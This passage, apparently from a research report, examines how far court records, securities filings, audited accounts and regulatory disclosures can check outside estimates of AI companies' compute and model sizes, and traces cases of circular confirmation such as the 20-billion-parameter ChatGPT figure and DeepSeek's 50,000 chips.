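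A single case like this isn't enough to set a discount for compute claims. Websites count their users continuously, and advertisers care about the result, whereas outsiders rarely learn how long a training run lasted. The size of the error also varies greatly within the same group of companies. Earlier reports of the chips at Colossus 1 added up to 230,000, and Anthropic put the number at over 220,000 when it rented the site in 2026, so hardly any discount was needed there (though Anthropic may have got its number from SpaceX). But Musk's January claim of a gigawatt was for a site that had about 310 megawatts, and the 8 percent discount suggested by the X figures would only lower the estimate to 920 megawatts.

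## Court records, securities filings and audited accounts

Musk risked very little by announcing a gigawatt cluster on social media before his company had one. A witness who lies under oath can go to prison, and a company that misstates an important figure in a prospectus may have to compensate buyers of its shares. These penalties make fabrication much less likely, but they do less to prevent vagueness and don't require a company to publish the figure a researcher wants.

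### What a legal penalty adds

US law lets people who bought shares in an offering sue the company over an important misstatement in its S-1, even if the company made it honestly. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they checked the document with reasonable care. Lawyers therefore ask for evidence behind each claim and loosen the wording of claims they can't fully support. For example, the "gigawatt-scale" cluster in SpaceX's prospectus combined both Colossus sites, according to Tunguz, whereas Musk had been talking about Colossus 2 alone. Colossus 2 had about 640 megawatts in April 2026, and Colossus 1 probably added around 300, so the prospectus's weaker claim was roughly true.

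The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not vouch for the figures in a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that any representation to the contrary is a criminal offense. The warning about a criminal offense applies to people who claim the SEC has endorsed the offering, though a quick reader could mistake it for a guarantee of the numbers.

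Legal documents also differ a lot in what stands behind them.

| Document | Who answers for it | Value as a check on a compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pleading, such as a complaint | Lawyers, who need only a reasonable basis for an allegation | Very little until evidence supports it |
| Sworn testimony | The witness, who commits perjury only by lying knowingly | Good for things the witness handled personally, but people forget and round |
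| Internal document produced in a lawsuit | Whoever wrote it, usually before the dispute began | Often the best evidence, if the document is complete and its terms are clear |
| Expert's estimate | An expert whom one side is paying | No better than the data the expert used, which may be public estimates |
| Unaudited passage in a filing | The company, its directors and its banks | Good for recorded payments, weaker for capacity and market claims |
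| Audited accounts | The company and its auditor | The best evidence of a year's spending |

An auditor compares a company's accounts with invoices, contracts and bank records, and gives an opinion on whether they are free of errors large enough to matter to investors. Auditors don't count FLOP. Audits normally cover whole years, and companies can include unaudited figures in their filings for the months since the last audited year. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 are probably unaudited.

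Some passages in a filing only repeat what outsiders have published. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists 41 sources for its market and industry data, including two SemiAnalysis publications and a history of H100 rental prices by the data firm Silicon Data. SpaceX warned that its own market estimates were "inherently uncertain and imprecise". A researcher who found a chip specification or a rental price in that prospectus might be reading an analyst's number to which SpaceX had added no knowledge of its own.

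### Redactions and excerpts

Lawyers and their experts in a lawsuit can often see technical records that the public can't, because the court orders them to keep the records confidential. The public version of a filing then has the numbers blacked out. Companies can also redact contracts attached to an S-1 if the missing terms are not material to investors and the company treats them as private. Prices and quantities are natural candidates for redaction, and an outsider needs them to turn a contract's value into a number of chips.

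Selective quotation is harder to notice than a redaction. Suppose an engineer wrote "we would need 25,000 GPUs if the board approves the larger run", and a lawyer quoted only "25,000 GPUs". The quotation would be accurate, but anyone who used it to check a training estimate might be comparing that estimate with a run that never took place. The other side can put the rest of the sentence in evidence, but it has no reason to do so unless the number of chips matters to the case.

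### Little compute evidence from the lawsuits

The amount of compute used to train a model hardly matters in the best-known court cases. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, is about whether OpenAI's leaders broke promises to run it as a nonprofit, so neither side had to prove a compute figure. The case made years of private correspondence public, but it doesn't seem to have revealed the total training compute for any recent OpenAI model.

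In a September 2016 email later produced in litigation, Altman sent Musk the terms that Microsoft was offering OpenAI, which he summarised as "$60MM of compute for $10MM". Altman was negotiating the deal, so he was in a position to know what was on offer. But he and Musk objected to parts of the terms, so the email doesn't prove what OpenAI eventually received. The discount is more useful, because an outsider who knew only that OpenAI had paid $10 million, and divided that by Microsoft's usual prices, would have underestimated the compute sixfold.

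The copyright cases are about which books and articles the companies copied. In its 2023 complaint against Microsoft and OpenAI, the New York Times described a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. The number in this pleading came from Microsoft's 2020 announcement, so the lawsuit added no new evidence for it. The complaint also didn't give the length of a training run or its utilization, which are needed to calculate total training compute from the number of GPUs.

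Copyright plaintiffs have more reason to ask about training data than about chips. A sworn figure for the number of training tokens would help researchers estimate compute by counting operations, but that method also requires the number of active parameters, which has little bearing on whether the company copied a book.

### Anthropic's spending

Securities filings have been far more useful. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026. It reported $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kanchwala, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, put the total for 2025 at $7.33 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, used the filing to calculate that compute spending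 per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. These figures are enough to reconstruct most of the history of Anthropic's compute spending.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense | Annual rate | How the figure is derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.94 billion | $3.8 billion | Revenue of $376 million times $2.51 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion | First half less first quarter |
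| Second half of 2025 | $5.0 billion | $10 billion | Full year less first half |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.3 billion | $13 billion | First half less second quarter |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $22 billion | Reported |

Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put compute spending for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. The October version of the S-1 left that quarter's revenue blank, and some people accused Anthropic of hiding it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it more likely that 26 days was too little time to prepare full results to the required standard, which seems right. A company can change a preliminary prospectus like this one. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) came three weeks after the first version, so anyone who scores an estimate against the S-1 should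 record which version they used.

#### Research and customers

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Downing described the customers' share as an estimate. This is probably unavoidable, because the same chips can train models at some times and serve customers at others, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing the cost.

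The split shows why estimating inference spending from revenue is risky. A third of $8.9 billion is $3.0 billion, so serving customers took at most 18 cents of compute per dollar of revenue. For 2025, Epoch had used a reported gross margin of 40 percent, which implies 60 cents. That margin may have been accurate for 2025, but applying it to Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 would have given an estimate of $9.8 billion for serving customers alone, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute.

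#### From dollars to chips and FLOP

The S-1 gives spending in dollars, so testing a chip estimate against it requires a price per chip-hour. At the $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour that Epoch assumed for 2024, $8.9 billion over six months would pay for an average of 0.8 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025 was 1.19 million, and Anthropic was adding capacity quickly, so that estimate fits the filing only if Anthropic paid less than about $1.70 an hour. That is plausible for a company that relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips. The test is easy to pass, but an estimate of 4 million would have looked wrong because it implied a price of about 50 cents an hour.

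The filing also helps check OpenAI's claim that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the claim is right, Anthropic's spending in the following quarter works out to about $9.6 billion a year per gigawatt, compared with the roughly $13 billion that OpenAI appears to have paid in 2025. Cheaper chips could explain the difference. At OpenAI's price, Anthropic's spending would have covered only 1.0 gigawatt, so the claim is plausible but the S-1 does not confirm it.

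The filing is nearly useless for checking compute estimates of an individual model. If Anthropic had spent the whole $8.9 billion on one training run, at $2 an hour and 40 percent utilization, the run would have reached 6.4e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, about 13 times Epoch's figure for Grok 4. No serious estimate for a model Anthropic trained in those six months would exceed that total.

Commitments to buy compute are an even less direct measure of how many chips exist. Forlini found $542 billion to $567 billion of these commitments in the S-1, while Parekh and Mowshowitz both gave about $800 billion. The three may have counted different contracts. Forlini separately mentioned $125.2 billion of lease payments for Anthropic's own data-centre programme and up to $120.5 billion for compute from SpaceX, and including both would raise the total to between $788 billion and $813 billion. Some of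 the contracts last 20 years, and most of the chips they cover don't exist yet.

### How the leaks about Anthropic compare

Epoch AI relied on reporting by The Information for its 2025 Anthropic figures, so they are a fair test of leaks about spending, although Epoch calculated the inference part itself.

| Quantity | Earlier figure | Figure from the prospectus | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.5 billion, projected in December 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | 2 percent too low |
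| Compute in 2025 | $6.8 billion, partly calculated by Epoch | $7.33 billion | 7 percent too low |
| All costs in 2025 | $9.7 billion, calculated by Epoch | Over $12.6 billion | At least 23 percent too low |
| Compute in the second quarter of 2026 | About $6 billion, planned | $5.6 billion | 7 percent too high |

The compute figures were very accurate by the standards of this field. Part of the 7 percent difference may come from definitions, since "compute and infrastructure" could include costs that a reporter's source left out. The corrected figure raises Anthropic's 2025 spending from 42 percent to 45 percent of OpenAI's reported cloud bill, which is still well below the 75 percent suggested by electrical capacity.

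Epoch's estimate of total cost was further off because it started from a leaked projection of a $5.2 billion loss in EBITDA, a profit measure that excludes depreciation and often share-based pay. The operating loss in the prospectus, which includes both, was more than $8 billion. Compute was 70 percent of Anthropic's 2025 spending by Epoch's figures, but at most 58 percent by those in the prospectus. The leak was probably accurate about EBITDA, but Epoch mistakenly treated it as a measure of all costs.

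The report that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 is harder to check. Josh You gave $433 million for 2023, and constant growth from that figure to $7.33 billion in 2025 would put 2024 at about $1.8 billion. But spending may not have grown at a constant rate, and the $0.94 billion spent in early 2025 is plausible after either total for 2024. The S-1's expense for 2024 would show whether the report is accurate.

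The $7.33 billion comes from a version of the prospectus that leaked about a month before the public filing, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*. The leaked and public versions agree on revenue for 2025, and the full-year compute figure fits smoothly between the half-year figures in the public one. This is good evidence that the leak was genuine, but not that Anthropic's accounting was correct, because Anthropic produced both versions.

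### OpenAI's audited accounts

OpenAI has not published an S-1, but figures from its audited 2025 accounts are public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the writer Ed Zitron obtained the accounts and the Financial Times verified them. They show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The verification makes forgery unlikely, but readers of the news coverage have only a few totals, not the complete accounts and notes that an auditor's opinion covers.

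Those totals provide a check on an earlier revenue leak. The Information had reported annualized revenue of $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, which is compatible with $13.07 billion for the year because OpenAI was growing. To average $13.07 billion and finish at $21.4 billion, annualized revenue would have had to start 2025 at about $5 billion to $7 billion, depending on how growth was spread during the year. That is plausible, since OpenAI's revenue for all of 2024 was $3.7 billion.

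The reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion is harder to check. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion, or somewhat less than $17 billion, went to Microsoft. Some of that was probably Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which buys no compute, and OpenAI also rented compute from other companies. If the revenue share and the payments to other suppliers were similar, the reported bill nearly matches the audited figure. If OpenAI paid other suppliers $4 billion more than Microsoft's revenue share, the reported bill was about 20 percent too low. The accounts can rule out only much larger errors, such as a true bill of $5 billion or $40 billion.

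The full document might also show whether Epoch was right to assume a two-year period when it used OpenAI's investor papers for 2024, because audited accounts normally include the previous year's figures and explain how the company spreads costs over time.

### The deleted SpaceX figure

Morningstar reported a figure of $2.7 million per megawatt from a draft of SpaceX's S-1, but SpaceX removed it before the public filing. Outsiders can sometimes see such changes because a company that files drafts privately must publish them at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. SpaceX may have been unable to support the figure or may have wanted to keep its costs from competitors. In either case, a researcher shouldn't give it the weight of a filed number, because investors can sue over what is in a registration statement when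 it takes effect.

The prospectus also confirms that the figure of $2.7 million per megawatt left out the chips. Tunguz found that $12.7 billion of SpaceX's $20.7 billion in capital spending went to AI. At $2.7 million per megawatt, that would have bought 4,700 megawatts, several times what the Colossus sites had.

Loan documents for Anthropic's new data centres give a better idea of normal costs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that five projects have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres for 1,428 megawatts of computing equipment. This comes to $10.6 million per megawatt for the buildings and their power and cooling, with individual sites ranging from $7.7 million to $13.3 million. These figures slightly understate the cost, because developers also invest their own money. Anthropic's chips are financed separately, at $34.5 billion for a little over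 a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Buildings and chips together therefore cost up to about $45 million per megawatt, close to the $43 million implied by Epoch's estimate for the first two clusters at Colossus 2.

SpaceX's draft figure is about a quarter of the normal cost of a building and a sixteenth of the cost of a working cluster. It might be accurate for an unusually cheap building. Lenders' documents are also limited evidence of compute, because they describe capacity that the borrower has promised to build.

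### The Trainium2 correction

A disclosure by Amazon exposed Epoch's biggest documented error in a chip count. Amazon designs the Trainium2 chip for its own data centres and doesn't sell it to others, so there are no sales to count. Epoch had inferred the total from what was known about Project Rainier, the group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. This method requires the number of chips at Rainier and Rainier's share of all Trainium2s, and an error in either makes the total wrong.

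Amazon then disclosed volumes for the chip. On 23 March 2026 Epoch AI replaced its inference with a model based on Amazon's figures, which lowered its estimate from about 2.5 million chips to about 1.4 million.

The discrepancy is small enough to ignore in estimates of global compute, but not in estimates of Anthropic's. Amazon rates a Trainium2 at roughly two-thirds of an H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the missing 1.1 million chips amounted to about 0.7 million H100-equivalents. That is around 5 percent of Epoch's January 2026 estimate of the world's stock, but more than half of its later estimate of all the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anyone who had assigned the missing chips to Anthropic, Amazon's main customer for Trainium2, would have been badly wrong about the company's compute.

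This case is closer to a proper test than most, because Epoch published the earlier number and then recorded both numbers and the reason for the change. Amazon's figure also appears to have been independent of Epoch's inference. Amazon had reason to be careful, since a listed company can be liable for misleading investors even outside its formal filings. But this is one error for one chip, so it would be unwise to multiply every similar estimate by 0.56.

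In January 2026, Epoch found a mistake in its code that had set prices too high and chip counts too low. Correcting the mistake gave more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. A reader who didn't know about this adjustment might take the agreement between Epoch's count and Nvidia's as independent confirmation of the estimate.

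In the same update, Epoch raised its estimate of Google's TPU capacity by 36 percent after feedback from experts, although its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5 percent. Most of the increase came from Epoch's conclusion that Google had moved to faster TPU generations sooner than previously assumed. No public document provided a check on either capacity estimate, and a filing that gave only the number of chips would not have revealed most of the error.

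### What only regulators see

Governments may already have the figures that would settle most arguments about training compute. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, for example in FLOP, and their training time, and to give this information to the European Commission's AI Office on request. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 1e25 FLOP. Officials must keep confidential information secret, and the summary that providers must publish covers training data, not compute.

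Even if those records became public, they would not always match outside estimates. The Commission's guidelines count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, whereas Epoch's main figure excludes fine-tuning. A provider could therefore correctly report 1.2e25 FLOP for a model that Epoch had correctly estimated at 9e24.

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could test compute estimates close to the Act's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. If outsiders estimate a model's training compute at 1.1e25 FLOP and the model is not on the list, their estimate may be too high. It may also be right, since a provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. A listed model may also be below the threshold, because the Commission can add models that it considers just as capable as those above it.

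## Circular confirmation: one source that looks like several

Outsiders can't see the regulators' records, so they often check an estimate by looking for other figures that agree with it. This works only if the other figures have a separate origin. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's electrical capacity started from OpenAI's investor memo, so it can't confirm the memo, although someone who found the two numbers separately might think it did. That would be circular confirmation, where two figures appear to agree because they share a source or because one is based on the other.

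Intelligence analysts call the same mistake circular reporting. Their standard example is the forged documents of 2002 about uranium from Niger, which looked better supported than they were because several agencies' reports went back to them. With AI companies the mistake is usually innocent, and it takes four main forms:

1. Many outlets repeat one source. Several sites stated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and all of them had it from OpenAI's memo.
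2. An estimate returns as a reported fact. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an Epoch AI newsletter, guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* credited Epoch but wrote that GPT-4o "operates with approximately 200 billion parameters", which sounds like a measurement to anyone who sees only that sentence.
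3. An insider repeats a public rumour, and listeners assume inside knowledge.
4. Somebody builds an estimate on a leak and later scores the estimate against the leak.

A patient reader can usually detect the first two by following links. The third is harder to detect because insiders often don't say where they got a number, and their jobs make asking seem unnecessary.

### What a repetition is worth

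Suppose a claim about a company's chips has a 20 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A report triples the odds if it is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false. Each additional independent report multiplies the odds again.

| Evidence | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 4 | 20 percent |
| One report | 3 to 4 | 43 percent |
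| Two independent reports | 9 to 4 | 69 percent |
| Three independent reports | 27 to 4 | 87 percent |
| Three repetitions of one report | 3 to 4 | 43 percent |

Someone who mistakes the last row for the one above it will be fairly confident in a claim that is more likely false than true.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, whether or not it is true, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Once we know what the guru thinks, the followers' agreement adds no further evidence, however many of them there are.

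Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), studied the opposite case, in which witnesses of doubtful reliability agree without having influenced one another. Their agreement can raise our confidence in both the witnesses and what they report, particularly when they would be unlikely to agree by chance. Two people who separately guessed a model's size would hardly ever both say 1.76 trillion parameters, so an exact match would make them more credible if they couldn't have copied. For closed AI models they usually could have, and honest independent estimates tend to differ by a factor of about two, so identical digits are more often a sign of copying.

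A journalist or an executive who could check a figure before repeating it does, in principle, add evidence, as Goldman allowed. How much depends on how often that person would have dropped the figure if it had been false. Suppose a repeater passes on every true claim and drops half of the false ones. The repetition then doubles the odds that the claim is true, which raises the probability from 43 to 60 percent. A second repeater who checks separately raises it to 75 percent, but one who calls the same spokesperson leaves it at 60. If the first repeater drops only one false claim in ten, the probability rises only from 43 to 45 percent.

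An employee's ability to check a figure adds little support for it unless the employee probably did check. Insiders who know a secret figure usually have to keep quiet about it, so an employee who casually prints such a number in a table quite likely doesn't know the real figure and got the number from a public source.

### ChatGPT's 20 billion parameters

This appears to have happened in October 2023. *CODEFUSION* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) presented a small model that writes code and compared it with larger systems in a table that included each one's size. The table listed ChatGPT, in the version gpt-3.5-turbo, at 20 billion parameters. OpenAI had never published that number, and most people assumed the model's size was closer to GPT-3's 175 billion.

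Every author worked at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and ran its models, so many readers assumed the table had accidentally revealed inside knowledge. On the *CodeFusion* discussion page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, one reader wondered whether the number was a typo and added that it would be big news if true. The Decoder concluded from GPT-3.5 that a model's size probably matters less than its data and training.

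The paper appeared on 26 October, and its authors withdrew it on 30 October. In a note, they called the figure "inappropriately sourced conjecture" and said that they had no direct knowledge of it and had "relied solely on this article", linking to a February 2023 Forbes article that said in passing that ChatGPT had 20 billion parameters. OpenAI had not yet released gpt-3.5-turbo when that article came out. xdots (2023), a Korean blogger, found that the revised copy on Microsoft's website listed ChatGPT's size as "Unknown".

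The note's explanation doesn't depend entirely on the authors' word, because the Forbes article appeared eight months before the paper and contained the same number. The speed of the withdrawal isn't evidence for or against a cover story, since Microsoft would have wanted to withdraw a real leak as quickly as a mistake.

The note shows that the paper adds no evidence for the 20 billion figure beyond whatever the Forbes writer had, and it isn't clear what that was. The figure could still be right. With the same training text, a 20-billion-parameter model would have needed about a ninth as much compute as one with 175 billion.

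The figure continued to appear after the correction. In *o1*, Thompson (2024) wrote that a paper "published and then quickly withdrawn by Microsoft" had revealed the figure, which makes the withdrawal sound like a reason to believe it. That sentence was still there when Thompson updated the article in June 2026. Thompson also writes The Memo, the newsletter that had called PaLM 2's leaked size confirmed.

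### Microsoft's sizes for GPT-4o and other models

The same thing nearly happened again fourteen months after CodeFusion, with *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft and the University of Washington that tested whether language models can find mistakes in clinical notes. *MEDEC* gave approximate sizes for seven closed models and grouped its results by size, with one heading for models of 100 to 300 billion parameters and another for GPT-4.

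This case is less clear-cut than CodeFusion because the paper never presented the sizes as fact. The version of 30 December 2024 already described most of them as estimates. A revision on 3 January 2025 added that the team had taken them "from public articles only" and could not vouch for them. The first article on its list of sources was Thompson's on o1.

| Model | Thompson, September 2024 | Erdil, 13 December 2024 | Ben Abacha and colleagues, 30 December 2024 |
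|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 1.76 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion, as an assumption | 200 billion | 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none | 400 billion | 175 billion |
| o1 or o1-preview | 200 billion | none | 300 billion |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 20 billion | none | 175 billion |

The three sources in the GPT-4o row are not three independent confirmations. Thompson wrote only that if GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters, o1 could have the same number, and he stated that he had "no inside information". Ben Abacha and colleagues took their number from public articles. Thompson's article is only an inferred source for it, and they could also have got it from Epoch, whose newsletter had come out 17 days earlier.

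Only Erdil gave a derivation. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 a second and cost $30. Erdil put these figures into a cost model for running GPT-4 on chips rented at $3 an hour, and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which Erdil rounded to 200 billion. This is real evidence, though it depends on OpenAI's profit margin and on the unofficial figure for GPT-4. If GPT-4 had 1.2 trillion parameters, the same reasoning would give 150 billion.

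The other rows count against the idea of a Microsoft leak. Ben Abacha and colleagues' figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was lower than Erdil's by a factor of 2.3, so Epoch's estimates don't support the paper's list as a whole. Two groups at Microsoft had also published sizes for ChatGPT that differed almost ninefold, so at least one group was wrong about a model its employer was hosting.

The paper's figure of 8 billion parameters for GPT-4o mini probably comes from a loose comparison with Llama 3 8B. According to *Mini but Mighty*, OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4o mini was about as big as Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B. Of those three, only Llama 3 8B had a published size.

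People still read the paper as a disclosure. In April 2025, Kellogg (2025, *Bluesky Thread*) called it "an incidental information leak" and reasoned that the writers must have thought the sizes were public. The thread's screenshot included the note that the sizes were unconfirmed estimates from public articles. Elsewhere, a commenter wrote that Microsoft had leaked GPT-4o's size, then cited Epoch's newsletter as a further estimate that agreed.

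Such figures stay in circulation because researchers need some number to plot. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026) lists GPT-4o's size as unknown and says no reliable estimate exists, but uses the best available guesses for one of its charts. It credits them to Wikipedia, The Decoder, TechCrunch and Reddit. Two of the four links concern GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o, and the Reddit post argues for about 8 billion active parameters in GPT-4o mini. The paper is open about all this, but a reader who saw only the chart, or counted the four links as four sources, would trust the guesses too much.

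Thompson (2026) later described Epoch's estimate of 200 billion parameters as a "useful external check" on his own figure for o1. Erdil was writing about GPT-4o and gave no size for o1. If o1 is GPT-4o with further training, the two models are the same size and the check is fair, but Thompson had already assumed that relationship.

An estimate with an independent basis agrees less well with the 200 billion figure. Li's test of factual recall, as Thompson quotes it from April 2026, gave about 720 billion parameters for GPT-4o, with a 90 percent range of 241 billion to 2.1 trillion. That range excludes 200 billion, though not by much, and Li's estimates have changed a lot. The April list put Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion, which Thompson counted as a match for his own estimate of about 5 trillion. A later version of Li's paper put the same model at about 1.3 trillion, which no longer matches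 Thompson's estimate.

### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

In January 2025 the 50,000 figure appeared to have many sources. Most of the people who used it were probably repeating Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, though the record of how it spread is incomplete.

Patel had reportedly posted on X in November 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips. In the week of 20 January, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." Fortune (2025) reported this alongside other experts' doubts about DeepSeek's claims. Wang added that DeepSeek couldn't talk about the chips because having them broke US export controls. He didn't name his source, and the link to Patel is an inference from the matching number and the timing.

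Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to the claim, according to Sherwood News, which considered most of the doubts about DeepSeek mere speculation. Musk knew a lot about buying Nvidia chips, but there is no sign that he knew how many DeepSeek had bought, so his reply was almost worthless as evidence. It must still have reached a very large audience. Dario Amodei then repeated the number, and his later correction shows that he got it from press reports.

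On 31 January, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". They estimated that the total included about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading and AI. Some H20s, the weakest type, were still on order.

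heise online's *DeepSeek* compared the two versions and suggested that Wang had confused the H100 with the whole Hopper family. It gave SemiAnalysis's breakdown as 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, so with the much slower H20s the 50,000 Hopper chips come to roughly 24,500 H100-equivalents. Wang's version doubled DeepSeek's computing power. It also made the accusation much worse, since only the 10,000 H100s would have had to come through the grey market. DeepSeek could have bought H800s legally until the US banned their export in October 2023, and H20s were still legal in January 2025.

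The estimate also became more definite as others repeated it. Patel and colleagues wrote "we believe" and claimed only that DeepSeek had "access to" the chips. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* says the company "has a fleet" of 50,000 chips and calls the estimate "a finding".

Patel and colleagues seem to have borrowed from Amodei in turn. Their article states that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, without saying how they knew. Amodei had just published that figure in the essay where he corrected his chip count, and they discuss his arguments elsewhere in the article. They may have had their own source for the cost, but the essay is the obvious candidate. Anthropic's chief executive and a leading chip analyst therefore appear to confirm each other on both DeepSeek's chips and Sonnet's cost, when each probably supplied one of the numbers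 and copied the other.

In April 2025 a US House committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips restricted from export to China, which is similar to the 50,000 figure. Those reports probably led back to SemiAnalysis, though this is again an inference. An official figure could be an independent check if it drew on information that governments have and analysts lack, such as export records and intelligence, but a figure taken from press reports doesn't.

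SemiAnalysis could still be right, since it follows the chip trade closely and may well have had good sources in it. But the evidence for the 50,000 figure is only as good as that one estimate, and other statements of the figure shouldn't raise anyone's confidence much.

### Scoring estimates against themselves

The fourth form of circular confirmation can affect even estimates published in advance. By July 2025, Thompson had estimated that xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 had 3 trillion parameters each. That November, Musk said that both were "based on a 3 trillion parameter model". Thompson presents this as two exact matches that validate his methods, and it is one of the few cases in which a company's head disclosed a figure for a closed model that someone had already estimated.

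The Grok-3 and Grok-4 matches are better counted as one. Thompson gave both models the same size because xAI had said publicly that Grok-4 was further training of Grok-3, so if he was right about the first, he was bound to be right about the second. He also writes that what he hears through private channels with several AI companies directly shapes some of his entries. He doesn't say that this happened with Grok, and he credits public evidence such as the size of xAI's data centre. But outsiders can't rule out that someone at xAI told him the number, in which case the match would show only that people at xAI agreed with each other.

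Forecasts about compute and model size have a related problem, because there may be only estimates to check them against. In the same newsletter as the GPT-4o estimate, Erdil gave an 80 percent chance that most of the next generation of leading models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Musk's remark helps with Grok-3, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and for most of its successors someone would have to infer the size from prices and speeds, as Erdil did. If a low price reflects a thin profit margin but is taken as a sign of a small model, the error will distort both the forecast and its score.

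Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many models will exceed 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028 has much the same problem. They fitted it to Epoch's database, and the natural way to score it is to check Epoch's count in 2028. Suppose Epoch's figures for closed models are consistently double the true values. Both the forecast and the final count would contain that error, so the forecast would look accurate even though fewer models had actually exceeded the threshold.

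Questions about training compute on public forecasting sites need a source to resolve them, and Epoch's database is the obvious choice. This is fine if the question openly asks what Epoch will list on a certain date, in which case a good forecaster will predict Epoch's habits along with the technology. But it is a mistake to cite the result afterwards as evidence about the models. For example, a question about when a model would first pass 1e26 FLOP, resolved using Epoch's database, would have resolved with Grok-3, based on xAI's statements and Epoch's assumptions about them. Questions could instead require a figure from the developer or a regulator, but then most questions about closed models would never resolve.

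## The GPT-4 estimate traced to its sources

The best-known compute estimate for a closed model is 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4. OpenAI withheld the true figure when it released the model, but researchers often compare other models with the estimate as if it were a measurement. The estimate has less support than it seems to. Several people in the industry vouched for details of GPT-4 in 2023, and Nvidia's chief executive appeared to do so in 2024, but nearly all of them were talking about the number of parameters, which isn't enough to calculate training compute. SemiAnalysis supplied all the inputs in July 2023.

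### Guesses from the spring of 2023

In March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, a commenter on an internet forum estimated its training compute at about 3e25 FLOP. The commenter assumed that OpenAI had run 25,000 A100s (the generation of Nvidia chip before the H100) for 90 days at 50 percent utilization, or half their rated speed. The commenter guessed the 90 days from when OpenAI said it had finished training, and 50 percent is at the top of the usual range for utilization. At 35 percent utilization, the same number of chips and days would give 2.1e25 FLOP.

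The commenter credited the 25,000 chips to a note from JP Morgan. When another reader asked for the source, someone linked to a note from a different bank, Morgan Stanley. Boughedda, writing for the financial site Investing.com, quoted Morgan Stanley's analysts: "We think that GPT 5 is currently being trained on 25k GPUs." If the commenter meant this note, the chip count was the analysts' belief about a later model. OpenAI could have used the same machines for both models, but the note doesn't establish that.

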